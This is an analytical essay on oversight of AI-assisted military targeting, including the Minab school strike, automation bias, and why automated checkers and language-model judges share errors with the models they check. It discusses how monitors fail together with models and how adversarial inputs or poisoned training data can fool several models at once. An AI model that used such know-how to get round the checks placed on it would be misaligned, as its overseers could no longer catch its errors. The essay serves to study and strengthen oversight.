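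The investigation could settle much of this, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Cohen reports that a general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a version in April, which Central Command has held since. In May, Central Command's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that the DIA almost always carries out after a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation replaced that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

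Outsiders therefore don't know who approved the school as a target, how long they spent on it or which images they saw. They also don't know whether the people who saw the warnings about old data knew the warnings applied to this site, or whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Without these facts, nobody can say whether more time, better software or a stricter rule would have saved the children.

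### How much time reviewers have

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams work in parallel around the clock, each has about 14 minutes per target.

| Period of the Iran war | Targets struck | One target every | Time per target with 10 teams | With 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | 3.1 minutes | 31 minutes | 2.6 hours |
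| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The figure for the first 12 days comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The number of teams is hypothetical because Central Command hasn't disclosed how many people reviewed targets. The first row probably understates the time available, because planners can review fixed targets before a war starts. Ten teams working through the last 48 hours before the war would have had about 29 minutes for each target on the first day's list. But once the fighting starts, reviewers have to keep pace with the strikes or let some go ahead without review.

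In fourteen minutes, a reviewer can compare two satellite pictures that are already on the screen, but can't order a new picture, wait for a satellite to pass over and ask an analyst what the painted lines on the ground are. So reviewers under this kind of pressure will mostly use the information the system has already gathered, which is where the error at Minab was.

Spreading review time evenly across targets would also waste much of it. Ten teams have 14,400 minutes a day. If they spent five minutes on each of 900 clear targets, such as radars in open country with recent images, they would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if somebody can tell which targets are doubtful, and warnings about old data could have helped them do so.

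The simplest way to gain time for review is to strike fewer targets. Steven Feldstein, the former official who described how commanders use these systems, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and that the war in Iran hasn't proved them right. If he is right, slower reviews would have hurt the war effort less than commanders feared.

### Decisions in a minute or less

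Air-defence crews often have little time to check a computer's classification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. They were free to hold fire, but they had no working link to other units that could have identified the aircraft, and the Tornado's identification signal apparently wasn't working.

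On 2 April 2003, a Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered an attack. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The crew were supervising the weapon, but they couldn't have stopped it without knowing that it was about to fire.

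The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and that the crews' largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched few ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce some shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

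Human reviews can be brief even when no incoming missile forces a quick decision. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza by how closely they resemble known militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, quotes the magazine's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

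An officer who checks only whether a target is male can catch only one kind of error. If Lavender flagged someone for using a militant's old phone, the check would spare a woman but not a man. If ten of every hundred men on the list had no connection to an armed group, the officer would approve all ten.

Israel's military disputed the magazine's account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders had chosen to require. This argument, which they make only in a footnote, doesn't rule out short reviews, since commanders could have accepted low confidence and also given officers little time. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate,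 automation bias isn't the main explanation for those deaths, and training officers to be more sceptical would achieve little unless commanders also required more confidence.

### A false report that someone caught

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four sources told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. According to Keating, military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed the incident had "almost started a war".

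Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have trusted a false summary, or asked a leading question and never looked for other evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers always left out where their data came from and how uncertain it was. She thinks AI obscures the source and makes it easier to be confident.

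The incident shows that people can stop an attack based on an AI-assisted mistake, even at a late stage. Boarding a ship takes longer than launching a missile, and the prospect of a clash with China gave many people a reason to check again. People give much less attention to a single building on a list of a thousand targets.

One caught error is also weak evidence of how often people catch errors. The military would need to know how many other false reports people missed, and some of those may never be discovered. If a strike destroys an empty warehouse because of an invented report, there may be nobody left to prove it was empty.

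### Helping people catch more errors

One promising remedy is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with about 200 online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These volunteers followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, people liked these versions least, which suggests that busy officers might switch such steps off if they could.

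An analyst in a targeting cell could describe a building from a recent picture before Maven displayed its label. If the description and the label disagreed, a second analyst would have to look. This check would take more time for every target, and it works only if the picture is recent. An analyst who read the DIA's entry for Minab before forming an independent opinion would still have called the school a naval base.

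A 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs work best when they get people to verify the output independently. Explanations from the software are less reliable, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, an officer who reads a fluent explanation of why a building is a barracks may think somebody has checked the claim.

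Training probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets' good results are consistent with this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused them. What officers learn may matter more than how much they learn about AI in general. If the report about Maven is right, some of Central Command's staff lacked one fact, that the software didn't check whether the intelligence was out of date. A short list of what a system doesn't check would be easy to write and to test people on.

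Showing people how uncertain a machine is can also help, if the estimate is accurate. The cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the claim of extensive testing probably made wrong advice more persuasive. A real model's good test record can mislead officers in the same way when distribution shift has made the model less accurate.

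The age of an intelligence entry is a simpler and more dependable sign that the information may be wrong than a model's confidence score. Commanders at Minab reportedly ignored warnings of this kind. A rule against striking any building in a town without a picture of it from the past month would make such warnings harder to ignore, although the people who made the rule could also suspend it.

An army could also plant false targets among the real ones and see how many its reviewers reject. Airport security services similarly insert images of guns and knives into X-rays of ordinary luggage. This keeps screeners alert, because they know some of what they see is false, and lets managers measure how many of the planted weapons they catch. For targeting, the planted cases should include a school that the database lists as a barracks, with a recent picture available to any reviewer who asks for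 it. The software would have to remove every planted target before any could reach a weapon.

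## Whether automated checks fail together with the models they check

When officers don't have time to examine every target, an army can add an automated check, a second program that flags or blocks what the first model proposes. The program doesn't get tired or rushed, but it does make mistakes. Critics reasonably ask whether it protects anyone or only adds another part that can fail.

It does both. A check that can only stop attacks will prevent some wrongful ones even if it misses many. How much it helps depends on how often it fails in the cases where the model has already failed:

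chance of an uncaught error = chance that the model errs × chance that the check misses, given that the model erred.

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the check misses 10% of those errors, uncaught errors make up 1% of all cases. If the check misses half of the errors, the figure is 5%.

The words "given that the model erred" matter because a contractor could show that its checking program gives the wrong verdict on only 10% of all pictures, even if the program misses most of the model's errors. This could happen because the checker may fail on the same pictures as the model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate protections fail for the same reason, such as fog, shared training data or an out-of-date map.

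### Why programs fail on the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem long before they worked with trained models. To make critical programs safer, some proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the system follow the majority result. They expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why working separately doesn't guarantee this.

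Their model gives every input a difficulty, θ. This is the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on that input. Two programs drawn at random both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives the chance that both fail:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two failure rates, as if failures were independent, gives the squared average. The variance is added to this and measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

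Suppose an image recogniser and its checker each fail on 1% of clear pictures and 50% of foggy ones, and 10% of pictures are foggy. Each then fails on 5.9% of all pictures. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 0.35% of pictures. But both fail on a quarter of the foggy pictures, which is 2.5% of all pictures, or about seven times as many. The checker therefore misses about 43% of the recogniser's errors, even though it is right on 94% of pictures.

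Real systems have easy and hard cases. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have changed since then, but bad weather would still affect every check that relies on the same cameras.

A checker with a different sensor could do much better. For example, a radar-based program might work well in fog but fail half the time on a different 10% of cases, such as vehicles parked close to buildings. It would also fail on 5.9% of cases overall, but rarely on the same cases as the camera model.

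| Checker, wrong on 5.9% of all cases | Both programs fail | Share of the model's errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard | 2.5% | 43% |
| Fails independently of the model | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| Finds different cases hard | 0.11% | 1.8% |

An ordinary accuracy test would give all of these checkers the same score.

Adding more programs of the same kind helps less than it would if they failed independently. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, a vote among five programs fails about 100 times less often than a single program, whereas with independent failures it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Voting can even increase failures if there are enough inputs on which more than half of the programs fail, because on those inputs each extra voter makes a wrong majority more likely. A check that can only block an attack avoids this problem, since adding another veto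 can't let through an attack that the others would have stopped.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their difficulty figures because nobody had measured any. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on a simplified weapon in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, work out whether they came from a threat, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program that had gone through several million tests.

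Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. The statistics in the paper imply that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. Program 3, from the University of Virginia, failed on only 0.23% of all cases. Program 25, from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 97 cases, and program 3 also failed on 94 of them. Program 3 could therefore have missed up to 97% of program 25's failures if used as a check on it. Comparing their outputs might have exposed some of these failures, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and the two programs may have had different results wrong. Program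 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 cases but never together with any of the nine Virginia programs, so any of those nine would have caught all its failures in this experiment. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the programs' overall failure rates.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student overlooked the same geometrical case when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. The student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

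Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines mathematically how debugging makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse. A weapons developer could have the same problem if it tested a targeting model and its checker on the same set of pictures, because the errors left in both would be the ones those pictures couldn't reveal.

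The experiment covered one task, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not generalize. They also didn't conclude that a second program is useless. Airbus has used separately designed programs in its flight controls for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the systems using them had apparently had no critical failures by then.

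### Language models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one large set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

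The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a check fails. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. An army that compared their answers would miss 60% of that half, or 30% of the first model's errors. The answers would differ on the rest, and somebody could investigate. But many targeting questions, such as whether a truck is military, have only two possible answers. Two models that are both wrong about the truck must agree, so on such questions the comparison would miss 50% of the first model's errors.

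Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by only about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on the other. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

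Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. Two good models agree on most questions just because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers. The markers favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51% against 41%). A language model that reviews a target list could be similarly lenient if a model like it wrote the list.

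These experiments used older models, but newer studies have found similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

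In the Colombian figures, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. A rule that accepted an answer only when all 15 agreed would therefore let through errors on at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. It would also reject every correct answer on which even one model disagreed. Those rejections would make the rule a poor way to give legal advice, but they might be acceptable in a bombing campaign where most targets can wait.

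Results for computer code are somewhat better than those for votes on exam questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews an experiment in which AI agents wrote several versions of the same programs, and a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, mixing different models achieved less than half of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and the result depended heavily on which models were combined.

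Image recognisers probably share errors as well. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the recognisers they tested made very similar errors, which overlapped with people's errors little more than expected by chance. A person may therefore be a more useful check on an image recogniser than a second recogniser, at least if the person hasn't already seen the label. This advantage may be shrinking, since Goel and colleagues cite later work in which models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

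### Learned checks and fixed rules

All the AI checkers in these experiments were trained models. Their main advantage is that they can notice things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a sports field painted on the asphalt beside a supposed barracks. But an enemy can deliberately create a common-cause failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that an input designed to fool one model can often fool others, and that false examples planted in widely used training data may corrupt several models at once.

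A fixed rule has no training data to corrupt, and engineers can read it line by line. But it still needs information about the world, and it can fail along with the model if that information is wrong.

| Rule | Information it needs | How it could fail along with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Don't strike a listed hospital | Coordinates and a no-strike list | The list and the target database rely on the same old records |
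| Don't strike a building that displays a red cross | An image recogniser's output | Smoke hides the cross and also confuses the targeting model |
| Don't strike outside a set area | The weapon's position | Jamming gives the weapon and the rule the same false position |

A ban on striking hospitals can be logically flawless and still fail to protect a hospital, because something has to recognise the building first. Arkin's ethical governor had the same weakness. A rule that uses a list of protected sites is less exposed to the model's errors, but it can't protect a clinic that opened after the list was compiled.

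### A check simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying the failure rates of two complex programs is not a safe way to estimate how often they fail together. Littlewood and Rushby identified an exception for cases where one program is so simple that it may contain no faults.

They took the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they were faultless, so it was allowed to fail up to once in every 1,000 times it was needed. A much simpler backup system that didn't depend on software could also shut down the reactor.

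Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. The two systems together can fail only if A fails on a particular occasion and B is imperfect. Whether B has a flaw is a fact about its design, which doesn't change from one occasion to the next. The failure of A on a hard case therefore gives no information about it, and one can multiply:

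chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect.

The result is an upper limit because Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Hard cases no longer invalidate the calculation, because they make A more likely to fail without making B more likely to contain a flaw. The formula also holds however unreliable A is, so A could be an AI model.

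There remain causes that could defeat both systems, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these, C, so that the limit becomes roughly

C + (chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect).

Suppose a targeting model is wrong 10% of the time, and engineers put the chance of any flaw in a short coordinate-checking program at one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that both fail together. If there is also a 1% chance (C) that an outdated record misleads both, the limit rises to about 1%, nearly all of it from the record. Updating the records could then lower the risk substantially, while further work on the program would barely change it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for systems like a reactor's, but the condition of the American target database gives no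 reason to assume a value that low.

A trained model can't serve as B because nobody could credibly claim that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, but an image recogniser that makes errors every day would fall far short of that standard too. The best candidates for B are programs that do very little, such as one that compares two sets of coordinates. Littlewood and Rushby note that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors", so even then the guarantee covers only what the program checks.

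### What the military changed in Maven

At Minab, the common cause was an old intelligence entry that still described the school as part of a naval base. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, identifies this entry as the basic problem and says it was carried through the whole targeting process.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the software since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open sources and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

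Using open sources is probably the most valuable change because they provide information that didn't come from the faulty entry, such as the school's business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. A simple version would look up each target's coordinates and flag any building that the map labels as a school or clinic. This wouldn't need a trained model, and the map's errors should be mostly unrelated to the DIA's.

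Such a comparison would still miss an unmapped village school, or a warehouse that displaced families moved into last week. An enemy could also register a barracks as a school. And if Maven uses a language model to weigh the sources, the model might wrongly discount a discrepancy between them, for example by treating the map as out of date.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. This restriction is sensible, because if a model could rewrite the records, one false inference might spread to every system that reads them. But a warning may then stay in Maven while a planner using other software sees the old entry unchanged. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab never reached the database either. To prevent a repeat, someone at the DIA would have to review each warning and correct the entry or explain why it was right, preferably before anyone could use the entry for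 a strike.

There are no public figures on how many outdated entries the new version catches or how many correct ones it flags. Running it on the Minab target again would prove little, because the engineers knew about that error when they made the changes. A fairer test would use buildings whose purpose had changed and which the engineers hadn't seen. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts remain concerned that wrong intelligence could still lead to deadly errors. Extra warnings won't help if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

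### What a check costs

A check produces false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated entries, and a program flags 90% of the outdated entries and 10% of the sound ones. It would give nine correct warnings and 99 false ones. If a team needs two hours to resolve each of the 108 warnings, the work would take 216 hours, or nearly 22 hours for ten teams working in parallel. Reviewers who find that 11 out of 12 warnings are false may also stop taking them seriously.

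The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk of a monitored system by multiplying the rate of missed failures by the harm each one does, doing the same for false alarms, and adding the two results. Postponing an attack on a building often does little harm, but blocking a gun that is about to shoot down an incoming missile could lead to the loss of the ship.

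A false alarm endangered an American Airlines flight in 1997. A monitoring system on the plane treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the system reset some of the electronics, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers hadn't expected the plane to roll that fast.

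Efforts to avoid false alarms can create new failures. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the plane's warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. The active fuel computer still counted as healthy, even though its commands weren't reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, but it made the independent warning depend on the system it was supposed to check.

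A targeting centre could make the same mistake. If staff grew tired of Maven's warnings, they might switch them off for any entry that the database rated as reliable. The database's own ratings would then determine whether staff were warned of its errors. Maven's designers would do better to find a more accurate warning sign. Littlewood and Rushby suggest something comparable for the A340, where monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier than waiting for a low fuel level.

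People may also rely on the check and, as Keating warns, ignore problems that it hasn't flagged. An officer who works alone might catch 80 of 100 wrong targets. If a program flags 50 of them, the officer might reject all 50 but trust the program and catch only 15 of the rest, so that 35 wrong targets get through instead of 20. The officer has become less careful about the errors that the program missed, so the two safeguards now fail together even if they used to be independent. Asking officers for their own judgment before they see any flags would reduce this risk.

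### When a fallible check still helps

A check can be worth having even if it shares many of the model's errors. The drone in the earlier example wrongly flagged 198 civilian objects and correctly flagged 95 military ones. Suppose its checker missed 43% of the false flags, as the checker that struggled in fog did, and blocked 5% of the real targets. It would still stop more than 100 wrongful attacks while blocking about five legitimate ones.

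This benefit depends on the checker being able only to block attacks. If it could also approve a target that an officer had rejected, its mistakes would cause additional wrongful attacks. Holding fire must also be reasonably safe, and officers must stay almost as careful as they were without the checker. In the drone example, their miss rate could rise by about two-thirds before the benefit disappeared.

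An army choosing between checkers should test them on the model's actual errors, because the most accurate checker may not be the most protective. A checker that was wrong on 20% of all cases, but whose errors were unrelated to the model's, would catch 80% of the model's errors. The checker that did worse in fog was wrong on only 5.9% of cases but would catch 57% of the model's errors. The less accurate checker would also block more attacks on real targets, so the army would have to decide how many it was willing to give up.

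## Whether testing can show that a system is reliable enough

An army choosing between two checkers has to measure how often each one fails. It also has to measure how often the targeting model fails and decide how many failures it will accept. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the ICRC gives a number, and people who propose standards compare weapons with very different things.

### How reliable is enough

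Many supporters of military AI would accept a system that makes no more mistakes than soldiers do. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect users to judge any AI system against their own performance before they had it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that one member of the Maven team told her "the machine can't be worse than a human".

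AI software can be worse than people at recognising objects. In 2024 Pentagon data, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Air Force Times. But software can do better than people at some parts of the job. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in under a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. A fair comparison would cover the whole task of deciding what to attack, and there are few good figures on how often people get that wrong.

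Some of the best figures on soldiers' mistakes come from the war against the Islamic State in Iraq. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of about 100 coalition airstrikes and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that roughly one strike in ten hit the wrong place. The rate may be lower outside towns. Because the two counts of strikes that killed civilians differ by a factor of 31, requiring an AI-enabled weapon to be "as good as a soldier" could be an easy standard or a demanding one, depending on which count is used.

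Engineers who build safety-critical machines, such as aircraft controls, use a much stricter standard. They have traditionally aimed for a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to follow this tradition. No image recogniser or soldier comes close to such rates. Applied literally, the standard would rule out nearly every weapon that has to tell civilians from fighters.

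A commander might instead ask for a weapon predictable enough that they can take responsibility for using it. This is close to Nathan Wood's view that reliability depends on the task and the user. The commander needs to know where the weapon makes mistakes in order to avoid using it there. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson describes how American planners apply this to a possible war with China. If civilian ships had time to leave a section of sea, the planners would use algorithms that could detect an object there but not identify it. They would be far less willing to accept the resulting errors in a city.

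Predictability is the most useful of these standards for someone planning an attack, but it doesn't limit harm. A commander could correctly foresee that one strike in five would kill civilians and order the strikes anyway. So the standard also needs an acceptable error rate, and somebody has to measure the weapon's actual error rate in each setting where it will operate.

### What a clean test record proves

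Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

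| Standard | Failure rate to beat | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Airstrikes in Iraq, as Khan and Gopal counted | 1 in 5 strikes kills civilians | 15 strikes |
| The same war, as the coalition counted | 1 in 157 strikes kills civilians | About 470 strikes |
| A commander who wants a known rate in ten settings | 1 in 1,000 in each setting | 30,000 trials, 3,000 in each setting |
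| Top level of the engineering scale for safeguards | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| Strictest target for aircraft controls | 1 in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights |

Weapons that search large areas make a lot of decisions, so even an error rate of one in 1,000 can produce multiple errors. The drone in the earlier example surveys 9,900 civilian objects. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them, it would produce about ten false flags per survey. If one in 1,000 strikes had been wrongful in the first 38 days of the Iran war, there would have been 13 wrongful strikes.

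The weapon also has to be much more reliable than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000, so an army that allowed no failures in the test would reject about a quarter of such weapons, even though they fail only a tenth as often as the army allows in use. The army would be under some pressure to blame the failure on bad luck and run the test again, which would make the result much weaker evidence of reliability.

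The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers fly a drone 30 times over 100 civilian objects, giving 3,000 trials. If haze on one flight makes the model misread several objects at once, the trials contain less information than their number suggests. A standard correction is

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of objects per flight and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275. A clean record would then show only that the error rate was below about 1.1%, and not 0.1%.

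### Why testing can't establish the lowest failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, explains why testing alone cannot verify the strictest reliability standards. In the paper's example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

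Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls, but the remaining faults are rare, and each takes longer to find than the last. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to make this extrapolation. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to under 0.1% as engineers worked through six faults. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. For the other five programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

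Testing can go faster if the system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers ran ten inputs a second. Software that proposes a few targets a day could also be run through its test inputs quickly, but someone has to establish whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program. That might mean finding out what a building contained on the day it was photographed.

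This argument has limited force against AI-enabled weapons, because nobody is close to needing a million-year test for them. A model that wrongly flags 2% of civilian objects has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 150 trials, and testing is well suited to finding problems of this size. The argument does count against claims that a trained model is as reliable as an aircraft's controls. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Engineers can claim more for a program simple enough to prove correct, such as one that compares coordinates.

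### When the test doesn't match the war

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble the situations in which the army will use the weapon. An experimental US Air Force model showed in 2021 that small differences can matter. Its developers had given it data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data, the model was right about 25% of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

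The model's confidence in its own answers was 90%, but it scored only 25% in testing. An officer who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning that three answers in four were wrong. News reports often mistake the 90% for the model's score in testing and the 25% for its score in the field.

Maven had similar trouble when it was moved between countries. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the success rate of its models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven's accuracy in snow was about 30%, half its usual rate, according to the Pentagon data. Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined.

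These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and there are no public figures for Maven's accuracy in late 2026. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since 2024, but measures this by speed and staffing. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's vision models, lists accuracy that can "meet or exceed" human performance among the agency's achievements but gives no numbers. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software had made targeting more accurate. The models may well have improved a great deal, but outsiders can't tell by how much or whether the improvement holds in snow.

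More recent evidence about drones is less encouraging. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had "not been successful" on the autonomous American drones she had investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. That month, Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. Missed targets don't themselves endanger civilians, but lowering the model's threshold to catch more targets would.

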